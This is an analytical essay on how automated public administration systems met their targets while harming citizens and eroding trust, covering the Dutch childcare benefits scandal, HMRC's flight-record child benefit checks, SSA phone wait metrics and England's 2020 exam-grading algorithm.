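The 2024 inquiry blamed all three branches of government. Cabinet and parliament had made bad laws, the agencies had acted unlawfully and the courts had failed to protect people. It also said the administrative courts knew about the devastating results. The Council of State disputes part of this. In NL Times' *Dutch gov't severely criticized in parliamentary hearings on benefits scandal* (2023), its senior judge, Bart Jan van Ettekoven, says the court long believed that parents would get payment arrangements because the tax authority always said they would.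 That might partly excuse the judges for not knowing how the authority collected debts, but they had approved the size of the demands.

Ministers also received warnings. In August 2013, officials told Lodewijk Asscher, the social affairs minister, that many of them considered full recovery very harsh for parents who had acted out of ignorance. Asscher responded by trying to inform parents better, and later testified that he should have asked whether the law was unjust. In 2017, the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of the CAF 11 families, but Menno Snel, the next junior finance minister, regarded their case as isolated until 2019.

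### Resignation, fines and evidence about trust

The cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021, a month after the first inquiry published its report. Mark Rutte's party still came first in the election that March, and Rutte returned as prime minister.

The regulator Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens fined the finance minister €2.75 million for unlawfully using nationality data (*Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021). It later imposed a €3.7 million fine for a blacklist of suspected fraudsters that also covered people outside the childcare scheme, as DutchNews (2022) reported. The tax authority used the blacklist from late 2013 to early 2020 and refused payment arrangements to people on it, according to NL Times' *Dutch tax authorities seriously violated GDPR privacy law with blacklist*.

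The fines and the resignation don't show how many people stopped believing in the state's right to decide. VU Amsterdam's *Restoring public trust in the Dutch Tax Administration* refers to significant damage to trust, particularly among people who suffered discrimination, but gives no figures. It describes a project that uses interviews, theatre dialogues and social media posts to study how people see the tax authority. These methods may explain why people distrust it, but they can't measure how far trust fell.

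As with Robodebt, a national survey could easily miss the damage. The 26,000 parents are equivalent to less than 5% of the roughly 583,000 households receiving the allowance when the regulator investigated, and they make up a far smaller share of voters.

It would be hard to show that the scandal stopped eligible parents from claiming the allowance. A parent who was wrongly made to repay €10,000 has an obvious reason never to claim again, and her friends may decide not to claim either. But claims can also fall for other reasons. Asscher testified that use of the allowance was already too low for his liking around 2013, because people were losing their jobs and needed less childcare.

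### The cost of compensation

When the cabinet decided in 2020 to compensate parents, it expected several thousand victims, but 44,000 people eventually received compensation. In June 2026, the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of them had not been victims, citing seven people closely involved and internal documents. *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (NL Times, 2026) summarises NRC's findings.

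The dispute is about warning letters. The government treated a parent as a victim of bias if the tax authority had stopped her allowance without first sending a letter giving her a chance to respond. Records showed that the authority had sent many of the compensated parents such a letter, and government auditors confirmed in 2026 that the records were accurate. According to NRC's sources, successive ministers had blocked the use of these records, and senior officials had ignored repeated warnings. The ministry replied that people had widely assumed the records were incomplete, so it had decided to believe the parents. It didn't explicitly deny the findings, but said it couldn't give a well-founded number without reassessing every file.

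The ministry has a point, since a letter doesn't prove the department treated a parent fairly afterwards. But its choice was expensive. Each of these parents received at least €30,000, so 20,000 mistaken payments would come to at least €600 million, or 24 years of the savings the business case required. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports that the ministry will not ask for the money back and that the mistakes delayed help for real victims.

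NRC's sources say that ministers and officials were afraid of being accused of treating citizens unfairly again. If that is right, the loss of legitimacy had a measurable financial cost, although nobody had measured how much legitimacy was lost. After accepting harm to innocent parents in order to catch fraudsters, the state paid thousands of people who may have had no claim because it wanted to avoid doubting a real victim.

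Many victims are still waiting for compensation. Hart van Nederland reported in *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) that one foundation handling claims for additional damages was completing about 300 a month in September 2026. It needed to complete at least 675 a month to meet the government's deadline of the end of 2027. The state may also have to pay more. On 25 November 2026, the district court in The Hague published a ruling that the state is liable for harm to the children of one affected parent. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti asked parliamentary questions about the ruling in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (2026).

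### Public demand for harsh enforcement

Martijn van der Steen, a professor of public administration, argues in Erasmus Magazine's *The benefits affair is also the consequence of a societal trend* that the public got the policy it had asked for. After the Bulgarian fraud, voters and MPs demanded zero tolerance. He says senior officials resisted this without success. The 2024 inquiry also found that MPs and journalists pushed for a tough policy. On this view, the department had plenty of public support in 2013 and lost it only when the victims became visible.

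The political pressure is well documented, but van der Steen offers no polling on what the public wanted. The Bulgarian fraud involved a criminal gang, and public anger at the gang is weak evidence of support for what the department did to parents. In late 2013, the cabinet assured parliament that it would act proportionately and distinguish deliberate fraud from honest mistakes. Weekers did warn MPs that law-abiding people might wait longer for their money, but a longer wait is very different from having to repay a whole year's allowance.

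MPs have less of an excuse than voters, because they had passed the laws and some had heard from affected parents. Van der Steen also gives a reason to be cautious about simply relaxing enforcement. He says Dutch people are unusually willing to pay tax, partly because they believe the government spends the money lawfully. A department that ignored fraud could therefore lose taxpayers' trust, even if it kept the trust of claimants.

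## Travel records and child benefit in the United Kingdom

In 2025, HMRC suspended child benefit for about 23,800 families because flight records suggested they had left the country, although most of them had not. The scheme was much smaller than those in Australia and the Netherlands, and HMRC began correcting it within weeks. It is unusually well documented, mainly in the National Audit Office's report of 24 June 2026 and a letter that HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), sent to MPs on 2 September.

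### How a missing flight came to look like emigration

With some exceptions, only people living in the UK can claim child benefit. Once HMRC has made an award, it may not hear from the family again until the child turns 16, so a parent who emigrates without telling HMRC can keep receiving the benefit for years. HMRC estimated that it lost £270 million to child benefit fraud and error of all kinds in 2024–25, or 2% of spending on the benefit. It had originally put the annual loss from people who had left the country at £10 million to £30 million, which it called conservative.

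In 2021, HMRC began talks with the Home Office, the interior ministry, about using the passenger details that airlines supply before international flights. They settled on the following process:

1. HMRC sent the Home Office the names, birth dates, addresses and national insurance numbers of claimants.
2. The Home Office looked for these people in its flight records and returned the details of anyone who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks.
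3. HMRC removed some of these matches, such as government employees posted overseas.
4. For the rest, HMRC staff opened an enquiry, suspended the payments immediately and asked the claimant to prove that she lived in the UK.
5. If she didn't reply within a month, HMRC ended her benefit.

The UK doesn't collect border data when people leave, and its data on arrivals isn't in the systems that the Home Office uses for sharing. The match therefore depended on finding airline records for both the outward and return journeys. Someone with only an outward record looked as if they had never returned. Airlines send the details before departure, so a person who cancelled at the last minute could still appear to have left. A family that flew to France and came home by ferry also seemed to have stayed there, because the match covered only flights.

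Some records were wrong. *'Deeply troubling'*, from The Detail, the Northern Irish news site that first exposed the problem, describes a single parent in Yorkshire whom HMRC believed to have moved to Spain. She had no passport, and she thought HMRC's letter was a scam and ignored it until her money stopped. Another woman had missed her flight because she was in intensive care with sepsis.

HMRC knew that the data had gaps, and the Home Office had advised using it only as a starting point for enquiries. HMRC told the auditors that staff, not a computer, made each decision to suspend. This was probably a weak safeguard, since those staff had little evidence apart from the match itself.

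Northern Ireland had the worst results. Many people there fly out of Belfast and back into Dublin, then cross the land border by road. The Home Office had a record of the flight out but none of the return. According to Marks, 744 of the 826 Northern Irish claimants who received enquiries were eligible, or 90%, compared with about 60% in the rest of the UK.

The HMRC official Jonathan Athow suggested in evidence to the Treasury Committee (*Work of HM Revenue and Customs*, 2026) that the pilot had missed this because it included only about 140 Northern Irish cases. That explanation isn't very convincing, because if close to 90% of those people were eligible, the pattern would have been obvious to anyone who broke down the results by region. HMRC's payroll check in the pilot may have hidden some of the pattern by removing people with jobs before staff opened an enquiry.

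### The pilot's results

HMRC tested the match between March and December 2024 on a random sample of 200,000 claimants. It opened 3,656 enquiries and found 61% of those claimants ineligible, compared with 50% in its other child benefit investigations. It estimated that the pilot had prevented £15 million in wrong payments. From these results, it projected gross savings of £366 million over five years and a return of about 14:1. The Cabinet Office and the Treasury usually expect at least 3:1 from work on fraud and error.

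The pilot also suspended payments to 1,411 families who turned out to be eligible. HMRC took the high hit rate as support for suspending payments first and asking questions afterwards. One aim of the pilot was to learn how claimants experienced the process, but the National Audit Office lists four kinds of performance data that HMRC monitored:

- the number of claimants whose details came back from the Home Office
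- the number of suspected frauds
- the losses prevented
- confirmed frauds as a percentage of cases opened

All four would be the same whether an eligible family got its money back after three days or three months.

### Why a wrongful suspension hardly changes the return

HMRC calculated the return by dividing its expected gross savings by its own expected costs. These figures, which include some smaller compliance projects, were £389 million and £28 million, giving a return of 13.9.

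HMRC expected to find about 75,000 ineligible claims. At the pilot's hit rate, that would take about 123,000 enquiries, at roughly £230 each. If HMRC opened one more enquiry, into a family that proved to be eligible, it would pay back the withheld benefit and its savings would not change. Its costs would rise by £230, and the ratio of savings to costs would fall from 13.8929 to 13.8927.

Adding 14,400 wrongly suspended families, the number that HMRC eventually confirmed as eligible in the 2025 rollout, would raise costs by £3.3 million and still leave a return of 12.4:1. HMRC could suspend about 440,000 additional eligible families before the return fell to 3:1. The calculation leaves out the hours a mother spends on the telephone and her late rent. HMRC could have included a price for each wrongful suspension, but it didn't. It paid only £3,200 in compensation for harm, which would lower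 the return by less than 0.002.

HMRC has limited staff, so checking eligible families leaves less time for claims that should end. This gives it some financial reason to care about accuracy, though not a strong one. At £230 an enquiry, the 2025 rollout would have cost about £5.5 million and saved £60 million, or about £11 for every £1 spent. These figures exclude the cost of correcting mistakes, which HMRC had not yet calculated when the auditors reported.

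Wrongly ending a family's benefit can improve the scheme's return. The £60 million came from about 9,500 claims, or £6,300 each, which is more than two and a half years of payments for two children. If an eligible mother never opens the letter, HMRC ends her benefit and can count a similar sum as saved. According to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*, HMRC later reversed about 14% of the pilot's findings of ineligibility on appeal. That figure would not include eligible people who gave up without appealing.

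### Three changes before the rollout

HMRC made two deliberate changes after the pilot. One moved the payroll check to the end of the process. Marks told the Treasury Committee that the purpose was to "streamline" the work, but the auditors heard that the main reason was a delay in getting experienced staff.

The other was the 14-page letter for people who had travelled to the European Economic Area. The pilot had shown that HMRC needed more information from claimants who might have kept their rights under the UK's withdrawal agreement with the EU. HMRC then sent 73 questions, up from 14 in the pilot, to everyone who had travelled to those countries, whatever their nationality. A British family back from a week in Spain could have to answer detailed questions about habitual residence and both parents' employment, and find letters from a school and a doctor. HMRC did not test the new form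 or consult its customer service specialists.

The third change, which nobody at HMRC planned, was a longer search period. The Home Office had looked for absences in the previous 12 months during the pilot, but it searched the previous five years for the rollout. HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun, because the proportion of claimants matched had stayed about the same. The longer period made it more likely that HMRC would question a parent about time she had spent abroad before her child was born.

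Operational, analytical and policy staff agreed the deliberate changes at a workshop in May 2025. No senior official was in overall charge of the scheme, and nobody formally assessed the risks. A cross-government board had to approve the wider use of the data, but HMRC did not tell it about the changes before final approval in July. HMRC considered the changes internal and outside the board's remit, which covered data sharing. The board therefore relied on the success of a process that HMRC was about to alter.

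Outside advisers had little chance to object. The Detail reports that HMRC mentioned to advice groups that it planned to add anti-fraud staff at one online meeting in January 2025, and kept no minutes. In October, a benefits adviser was still emailing HMRC to ask whether it was really checking claims against flight records.

### What the rollout found

HMRC opened a few hundred enquiries a week in August 2025 and more than 5,000 a week by late October. Calls from claimants rose from 4% of active enquiries in mid-September to 13% at the start of October. HMRC recognised the problem around mid-October and stopped opening new enquiries at the end of the month.

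By mid-November, HMRC had restored 5,327 payments automatically after the simpler payroll check. Other claimants could confirm by telephone that they lived in the UK, without sending documents. HMRC apologised and backdated the withheld payments. By the end of December, it had finished 93% of the enquiries into eligible families, leaving about 1,000 families waiting into the new year.

By 27 July 2026, according to Marks, HMRC had confirmed 14,400 families as eligible and 9,300 as ineligible, with about 100 enquiries still open. It estimated the savings at about £60 million, compared with the £128 million it had originally expected in the first year. Part of the shortfall arose because the backlash led HMRC to postpone investigating about 14,700 matches. If 38% of those claimants were also ineligible, HMRC would have found another 5,600, about half the number by which it missed its target.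 HMRC therefore made the scheme less successful even by its own measure when it ignored the effect on families.

The early results looked far worse than the final ones. In January 2026, Marks told the Treasury Committee that 71% of the families were eligible and that HMRC had confirmed only about 5% as ineligible. Some of the difference was due to a recording error. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026) explains that HMRC had included cases it never opened. Most of the difference was due to timing, because eligible people want their money back and reply quickly, while someone who has emigrated may never answer. HMRC's corrected figures show 1,000 ineligible claimants at the end of December and 9,600 at the end of February, after it had closed thousands of the remaining cases.

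Both final counts are therefore uncertain. The 9,300 may include eligible people who didn't reply, and the 14,400 may include some who had moved abroad but said otherwise by telephone. The National Audit Office thought telephone confirmation had probably lowered the standard of evidence.

The published hit rates also use different bases:

| Stage and basis | Ineligible | Total | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
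| Pilot, enquiries opened | 2,245 | 3,656 | 61% |
| Pilot, including matches removed by payroll check | 2,245 | 4,183 | 54% |
| 2025 rollout, all cases, April 2026 | 9,010 | 23,794 | 38% |
| 2025 rollout, closed cases, July 2026 | about 9,300 | about 23,700 | 39% |
| 2025 rollout, excluding cases cleared by payroll check | 9,010 | 18,467 | 49% |

The auditors' 38% is a share of all cases, including 628 that were still unresolved. The auditors treated 507 of these as open because the claimants had asked HMRC to reconsider a finding of ineligibility. HMRC's 39%, from three months later, is a share of closed cases, and HMRC seems to count a claimant as ineligible until a review succeeds. Marks said that the remaining reviews might lower the rate by about one percentage point, so the two figures are largely consistent.

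On a like-for-like basis, measured accuracy fell from 54% in the pilot to 38%. HMRC attributes the fall to the more lenient telephone process. If that is right, some of the apparent fall in accuracy came from HMRC's attempt to treat people better.

### What HMRC could not report

During the rollout, HMRC tracked eligible and ineligible claims, losses prevented and the number of calls, but it had no targets for how it treated claimants. It told the auditors it could not say how long eligible families had waited on average to get their money back because it opened and closed cases on a rolling basis. That is a poor explanation, since an average needs only two dates for each family. Without that average, HMRC can't say how much money eligible families went without. At 2026–27 rates, a family with two children loses about £45 for every week of suspension.

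HMRC also didn't know how many people had received the 73-question form, although it believed the majority had. In January 2026, a Treasury minister told Parliament that HMRC could not completely separate the families cleared by payroll records from those who had supplied their own evidence (Tomlinson, 2026, *Child Benefit*). The distinction matters because HMRC never needed to contact the families that payroll records could clear.

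Counts of the families whose payments were wrongly suspended also vary. A summary on the National Audit Office's website refers to more than 8,000 eligible claimants. That figure apparently leaves out the 5,327 whose suspended payments HMRC restored after the later payroll check.

### Public trust and the lack of complaints

The National Audit Office concluded that the rollout had damaged public trust. As evidence, it cited widespread media coverage, scrutiny in Parliament and HMRC's own acknowledgement of the damage, but no survey. Andrew Snowden, a Conservative MP, told The Detail that the errors had "badly undermined" trust in reform of the benefits system, but the article includes no polling either.

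HMRC replied that complaints had stayed low and that by April 2026 it had paid compensation to only 51 people, an average of about £63 each. These figures are weak evidence that families were content. The complaints figure covers all of HMRC's compliance work on child benefit, so it could hide an increase caused by one scheme. Complaints about child benefit also didn't rise in October, when thousands of people were calling and HMRC had decided something was wrong.

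The compensation figure adds little, because HMRC says complaints are one of the main things that lead to compensation. Claimants also had to show financial loss or distress. Only about one in 280 eligible families received compensation. Some of the others may have been satisfied with an apology and a backdated payment, and some may have thought complaining was not worth the trouble.

The auditors' evidence is somewhat better, because it includes HMRC's own admission. But it mainly shows how MPs and journalists reacted, and they did not dispute HMRC's right to investigate. Dunton (2025), in *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown*, quotes Meg Hillier, who chairs the Treasury Committee, calling the rollout "cavalier", but she told Marks at the January hearing that the committee had "no problem" with HMRC pursuing fraud and error. The critics objected to how HMRC had used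 its power, which is only one part of perceived legitimacy. Nobody knows how many of the 14,400 families also came to doubt that HMRC should have the power at all, though HMRC has their addresses and could ask them.

### The 2026 restart

HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026 with 50 new enquiries a week. It now checks payroll records first and gives claimants a month to reply before it suspends payments. Those who don't reply have another month to send evidence before HMRC decides whether to end the benefit. The initial form has 15 questions, and claimants can upload documents online. The Home Office has added ferry and Channel Tunnel journeys to the data match. HMRC excludes Northern Irish claimants who travelled to Ireland. It briefly excluded all other Northern Irish travellers too, but brought them back in April because they were ineligible at a similar rate to claimants in the rest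 of the UK.

Waiting a month before suspending payments is the main protection for eligible families, and by HMRC's own accounting it costs little. If all 9,300 ineligible families in the 2025 rollout had two children, an extra month of benefit at 2026–27 rates would have cost about £1.8 million, or 3% of the estimated savings, and HMRC could have tried to recover that money. If HMRC had measured wrongful suspensions, it might therefore have changed the original design.

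The National Audit Office recommended that HMRC monitor claimants' experience alongside its compliance results, make it easier for eligible people to prove their case and analyse how risks differ between groups. It also said HMRC should reassess a scheme's risks and costs when it can't get the staff it planned for. Marks accepted all the recommendations. But the September letter, which gives monthly counts of eligible and ineligible claimants, still has no figures for how long claimants waited.

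Marks also expected the scheme to save less than the £350 million forecast in 2024. To limit the shortfall, HMRC and the Home Office are considering searching a longer period of travel history. HMRC says it would this time exclude absences from before the family's child benefit award began.

By 27 July, HMRC had opened almost 4,100 enquiries under the new process and closed about 650, finding almost half of those claimants ineligible. Marks compared this with 39% in the first rollout. However, the 39% was calculated from a group that included people cleared by the later payroll check, whom HMRC now removes before it opens an enquiry. Without them, about half of the claimants in the first rollout were also ineligible, so HMRC may be no better at choosing among the remaining claimants. The new rate could still rise as HMRC closes the cases of people who haven't replied. The more important change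 for eligible families is that they now keep their payments while HMRC checks, provided they answer the first letter in time.

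## Telephone automation at the US Social Security Administration

The US Social Security Administration (SSA) pays retirement, disability and survivors' benefits to about 75 million people. It made shorter waits on its national telephone line one of its main targets, and it met that target in 2025 and 2026. But its measure left out most of the waiting, because the agency counted people who accepted an immediate offer of a callback as having waited no time.

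People can lose income while they try to get through on the telephone line, even though the line doesn't decide who gets benefits. *How AI Is Changing Social Security Customer Service*, published by AARP, an organisation for older Americans, describes an 84-year-old woman in Alaska whose payments stopped after she closed a bank account. She couldn't reach an employee, the callback she requested never came, and she solved the problem only with help from a senator's office.

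Most of the evidence comes from the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration’s Telephone Metrics* (2025), an audit by the agency's internal watchdog. Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, requested the audit, which covers fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025).

### The new phone system and its bot

The agency moved its national phone line to a cloud-based system in August 2024. The old system could hold about 12,000 calls before callers got busy messages, while some single queues on the new one can hold 40,000. In April 2025, the agency added a bot that answers 74 common questions. It asks callers how it can help, and those who want a person can try saying "agent". Former officials told KFF Health News (*Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot*) that the Biden administration had tested such a bot but held it back because it wanted to clean up the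 policy information behind the answers first.

The auditors report that automation handled about 300,000 calls a month in fiscal 2024 and almost 2.9 million a month in fiscal 2025. The real increase was probably much smaller, because until April 2025 the new system counted each automated response as a call. Someone who asked about a replacement card and then about an office address was counted as two calls. Bisignano (2025), the agency's commissioner, sent Warren a table showing 11.2 million automated calls in the first 11 months of fiscal 2024, or about a million a month. It shows roughly twice as many, 2.1 million a month, between May and August 2025, after the agency had corrected its counting.

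The auditors' total supports the higher starting point for automation. They found that the agency served 68 million callers in fiscal 2025, 65% more than the year before, which implies about 41 million in fiscal 2024. Employees served roughly 28 million of those, leaving about 13 million for automation. At 300,000 a month, automation would have served only 3.6 million.

The agency also defines "served" loosely. It counts a call as abandoned in the automated system only if the caller hung up without giving a response or completing a task, so someone who asked a question, heard an irrelevant answer and gave up seems to count as served.

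### How an hour on hold became 16 minutes

The agency's target is for "average speed of answer", the average time from when a caller asks to speak to an employee until an employee picks up or the caller accepts a callback. The system offers a callback to anyone whose estimated wait is more than five minutes. A caller who accepts the first offer counts as a wait of zero minutes, while one who holds for 20 minutes and then accepts a later offer counts as a wait of 20. The average excludes the wait for the callback and all time spent on calls that never reach an employee.

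In fiscal 2025, employees answered 9.3 million calls from people who had stayed on hold, and called back another 23.8 million. Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* puts the average time on hold at 59 minutes. If everyone who got a callback had accepted the first offer, the sum would be:

- Time on hold: 9.3 million × 59 minutes = 549 million minutes
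- Callbacks: 23.8 million × 0 minutes = 0
- Average: 549 million ÷ 33.1 million callers = 16.6 minutes

The agency's 12 monthly wait times average 16 minutes. The Social Security Administration's *Annual Performance Report FYs 2025–2027* lists an official result of 15 minutes for the whole year, against a target of 18. In June 2025, 80% of the callers who reached an employee did so through a callback, and the rest held for an average of 64.5 minutes. Counting each callback as a wait of zero gives an overall average of 12.9 minutes. The agency published 13.3, and the difference probably comes from people who held for a while before accepting a callback.

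People who took callbacks waited 109 minutes on average. If that wait is counted in full, callers overall waited about 95 minutes between asking for an employee and speaking to one.

Waiting for a callback is much less unpleasant than spending an hour on hold, so adding the two times together is unfair to the agency. But if the average excludes callback waits, the agency can lower it by moving people from hold to callbacks, even if nobody reaches an employee sooner. Bisignano's table suggests that this happened. The last row below is calculated from the first three.

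| | Oct 2023–Aug 2024 | Oct 2024–Aug 2025 | Aug 2025 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callbacks, as a share of calls employees handled | 31% | 73% | 62% |
| Average time on hold | 41 min | 57 min | 22 min |
| Average wait for a callback | 71 min | 113 min | 64 min |
| Average speed of answer | 29 min | 16 min | 9 min |
| Estimated average time to reach an employee | 50 min | 98 min | 48 min |

Average speed of answer fell by almost half between the first two periods, even though both kinds of wait got longer and the estimated time to reach an employee roughly doubled. If the share of callbacks had stayed at 31%, the average would have risen to about 39 minutes, because holds lasted 57 minutes. Callers were better off in the second period only if they minded a minute of waiting for a callback less than about a fifth as much as a minute on hold.

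The comparison is imperfect because the fiscal 2024 figures come from the old phone system and the auditors did not check them. Calls also surged in early 2025 after Congress passed the Social Security Fairness Act, which affected more than 3.2 million beneficiaries. The surge helps explain why people waited longer, but not why the agency's average improved.

The definition could also explain why the agency's figures appear to conflict. In a letter published in June 2025, Sen. Elizabeth Warren called an average wait under 20 minutes impossible because the agency's own dashboard showed that it had answered less than 10% of calls within that time (Office of Sen. Elizabeth Warren, 2025). Both figures could be right if the dashboard measured the wait for a callback until an employee rang, while the average counted that wait as zero. For the full year, the agency reported an average wait of 15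 minutes but a "service level" of only 13.9% for waits under ten minutes.

### Callers who reached nobody, or only the bot

About 25 million of the 94 million calls in fiscal 2025 ended without any service. Around 3 million callers got a busy message. The agency classed another 21.3 million calls as abandoned in the queue. This category includes callers who hung up, callers who missed three callback attempts, and callers whom staff had not called back by the end of the day. The agency cancelled the outstanding callbacks, so a person who had waited all afternoon had to call again. That wait did not count toward the average speed of answer.

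Bisignano's table shows that only 55% of calls seeking an employee reached one in the 11 months to August 2025, slightly down from 58% a year earlier. These figures count calls, so someone who tried five times may be counted five times.

After callers speak with an employee, the agency offers them a survey that asks whether the employee was clear and respectful and whether the agency resolved their problem. Among people who answered the last question, 87% said the agency had resolved their problem on first contact. Tyler found that respect is one of the things people look for in an authority, so this survey is closer to procedural justice than any measure HMRC had. But the agency doesn't offer it to callers who dealt only with automation, who accounted for 37% of all calls. They can use the feedback form on the agency's website, but that form covers every kind of service.

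The evidence on the bot's answers is mostly anecdotal. AARP called about 25 times and found that the bot sometimes couldn't answer basic questions about spousal and survivor benefits, or confused retirement benefits with a separate programme for people on low incomes. A legal-aid lawyer in Philadelphia told AARP that a client had asked whether the agency had processed a request to reconsider an overpayment, and the bot had replied with information about railroad pensions. The lawyer also said the bot had improved dramatically since its launch. These accounts aren't enough to estimate how often the bot fails.

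The agency also dropped a satisfaction target for three online services: retirement claims, disability claims and replacement Social Security cards. It had aimed to raise scores by 2% in fiscal 2025, but missed by enough to suggest that satisfaction with all three had fallen. The disability service scored 72.7% against a target of 76.3%. The target didn't cover the telephone line, but it was one of the few formal targets that depended on what the public thought.

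### The figures that left the website

In March 2025, the agency began publishing average waits on hold and for callbacks. In April, it replaced these with different figures, some updated every two minutes. That summer, soon after Bisignano took over, it removed the current waits on hold and for callbacks and the number of people waiting for each, but kept the average speed of answer. Nextgov's *SSA watchdog to audit agency’s performance metrics* (2025) dates the removal to June, while the auditors' list dates it to July. The Office of Sen. Elizabeth Warren's *Warren Investigation Reveals Trump’s Social Security Administration Removed Key Metrics* (2025) counts 48 missing measures across all the agency's work.

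Bisignano replied to Warren that the page now had 30 measures, compared with 11 under President Biden, and that the 11 had not included waits on hold or for callbacks. The agency had therefore removed figures that the public had seen for only a few months. It still tracked them, and his reply included the averages.

He had earlier told House lawmakers that the waiting times were "discouraging" and might stop people from calling, according to KFF Health News. He may be right about some callers, but others would have used a live figure to choose a quieter time of day. Without it, they had only an average far below the wait they were likely to face.

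The agency and Warren both claimed the audit as a victory. The agency's press release, *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security*, quoted the finding that its published figures were accurate and its service had improved. The release also called average speed of answer the "average wait time". Warren told Nextgov that Bisignano had lied about wait times.

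The auditors found the figures accurate in the sense that they could recalculate them from the phone system's data, but they did not endorse average speed of answer as a measure of how long people wait. Their finding that service improved rests largely on that average and on the number of callers served, which was inflated by double counting. At a congressional hearing in June 2026, described in the Office of Rep. Larson's *Social Security chief touts customer service metrics* (2026), Bisignano defended the measure by saying that every industry uses it. Even if that is true, Social Security callers, unlike bank customers, cannot switch to another provider when waits are long.

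### More staff on the phones

For fiscal 2025 as a whole, the critics have the better case on waiting times. From July 2025 onward, the agency's case is much stronger, though the bot probably wasn't the main reason waits fell. The number of employees available to answer the line had fallen from about 4,700 in October 2024 to just over 4,000 in June 2025. In July, the agency began assigning about 1,000 field office employees to the phones each day. Within a month, the average time on hold fell from 65 minutes to 21, and the average wait for a callback fell from 115 minutes to 60.

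Daily calls also fell by about an eighth that month, so the shorter waits weren't due only to the extra staff. The bot presumably kept some simple questions out of the queue, but it had been running since April, and waits got longer between May and June.

By June 2026, the agency had reassigned more than 2,000 employees to the phone line, taking them away from processing claims and helping visitors. The auditors did not examine the effect on field offices. According to agency figures, average waits for visitors continued to fall, but the share of disability appointments held within 28 days dropped from 79% in May 2025 to 70% in August. That was still higher than the 63% recorded a year earlier. At the June hearing, Democratic members of Congress complained that reassigned staff reportedly got three hours of training and that some could not answer callers' questions.

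The best evidence of real improvement is a table that the Social Security Administration sent to Senator Susan Collins, covering October to April in three successive years. The phone line received 48 million calls in the 2026 period, almost the same as two years earlier, but employees served 22.9 million callers, up from 16.3 million. The share of callers who reached an employee rose from 55% to 75%. Neither figure is affected by counting a callback as a wait of zero minutes.

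The Social Security Administration (2026) announced an average speed of answer of 0.6 minutes for July 2026. The average for the full fiscal year was 5.6 minutes, just inside the target of 6, and callers had received no busy messages for six months, according to *Social Security Administration Reports Best Performance in Agency History* (2026). Neither announcement gives the wait for a callback, which makes the averages harder to interpret. An average of 0.6 minutes could mean that employees answered almost everyone within a minute or so, or that 95% of callers accepted a callback immediately and the other 5% held for 12 minutes.

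The agency also uses different baselines. In its July announcement, it claimed a 98% reduction from 34 minutes in fiscal 2024, but 34 minutes was the average for the first seven months of that year, and the full-year figure was 27.6. At the June hearing, Bisignano claimed an 89% reduction from 42 minutes, the figure for the worst month of that year.

Kathleen Romig, a former agency official who works at the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a left-leaning research group, told The Daily Upside that such large gains after deep staff cuts were hard to believe, though she hoped she was wrong (*Has Customer Service Actually Improved at the Social Security Administration?*). The rise in calls answered is easier to believe because the agency put many more people on the phones.

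### No measured fall in legitimacy

Polls do not show that the agency lost public support after it introduced the bot. The Pew Research Center (2025) found that 58% of US adults viewed the agency favourably in August 2025, compared with 53% in July 2024 and 61% in March 2023. YouGov's *Trust in Government Agencies* (2026) found that 43% rated it trustworthy and 17% untrustworthy in February 2026, but a single poll cannot show whether trust changed.

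Satisfaction surveys don't settle the matter either. The American Customer Satisfaction Index (ACSI, 2024) gave the agency about 71 out of 100 before the bot was in use. ACSI's *Citizen Satisfaction with Federal Government Climbs to Highest Score* (2025) reports a 19-year high for federal services overall, while Forrester's *US Federal Government Customer Experience Suffers Its First-Ever Significant Decline* reports a fall in 2026. Both are federal averages, so they can't show how satisfaction changed at one agency or on its telephone line.

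In a July 2025 letter published by her office, Senator Elizabeth Warren and other senators wrote that poor communication about the phone bot "breeds distrust in the agency and its leadership". Pew's figures from a few weeks later don't support this claim for the public as a whole. As in Australia and the Netherlands, though, a national poll could miss a loss of trust among the people directly affected.

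A fall in the polls would also have been hard to attribute to automation. ABC News' *After long waits at the Social Security Administration* (2026) reports that the agency shed 7,000 workers early in President Trump's second term, while Trump and Elon Musk falsely alleged that millions of dead people were receiving benefits. Complaints about the phone line mostly concerned access and honesty, and critics such as Warren wanted the agency to serve more people, not to have less authority over benefits.

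## The algorithm that set exam grades in England in 2020

When exams were cancelled in 2020, about 275,000 A-level students and 950,000 students taking GCSEs, the exams most pupils sit at 16, still needed grades. The education secretary directed Ofqual to keep the distribution of grades similar to earlier years. Ofqual came close to meeting this target, so the exam grades are a better test of the claim that a system can meet its target and lose public legitimacy than Robodebt, which did not deliver its promised savings. Ofqual published its account of the algorithm's design on A-level results day, in *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020).

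### Why Ofqual adjusted teachers' grades

For each subject, Ofqual asked schools for the grade each pupil would most likely have achieved and a rank order of the pupils. Past research suggested that about half of teachers' predicted grades were right, a third were too high and a sixth were too low. However, the predictions correlated fairly strongly with the real results, at 0.76 to 0.85. Teachers were better at ranking pupils than at predicting their grades.

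Schools had closed, so Ofqual couldn't train teachers to apply a common standard. Almost all the teachers it interviewed afterwards had predicted how pupils would do on a good day. Teachers' grades would have put 37.7% of A-level entries at A or above, compared with 25.2% in 2019. The year before, that figure had moved by one percentage point. Ofqual therefore used teachers' rankings of their pupils, and mostly used statistics to decide how many of each grade a school should get.

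### Choosing among eleven models

Ofqual decided to predict the spread of grades for each school in each subject, after rejecting two other approaches. Lowering all teachers' grades by the same amount would have left pupils of generous teachers ahead of pupils of strict ones. Predicting each pupil's grade from their earlier exams would have overridden the teachers' rankings on weak evidence, and Ofqual thought people might consider it "akin to profiling".

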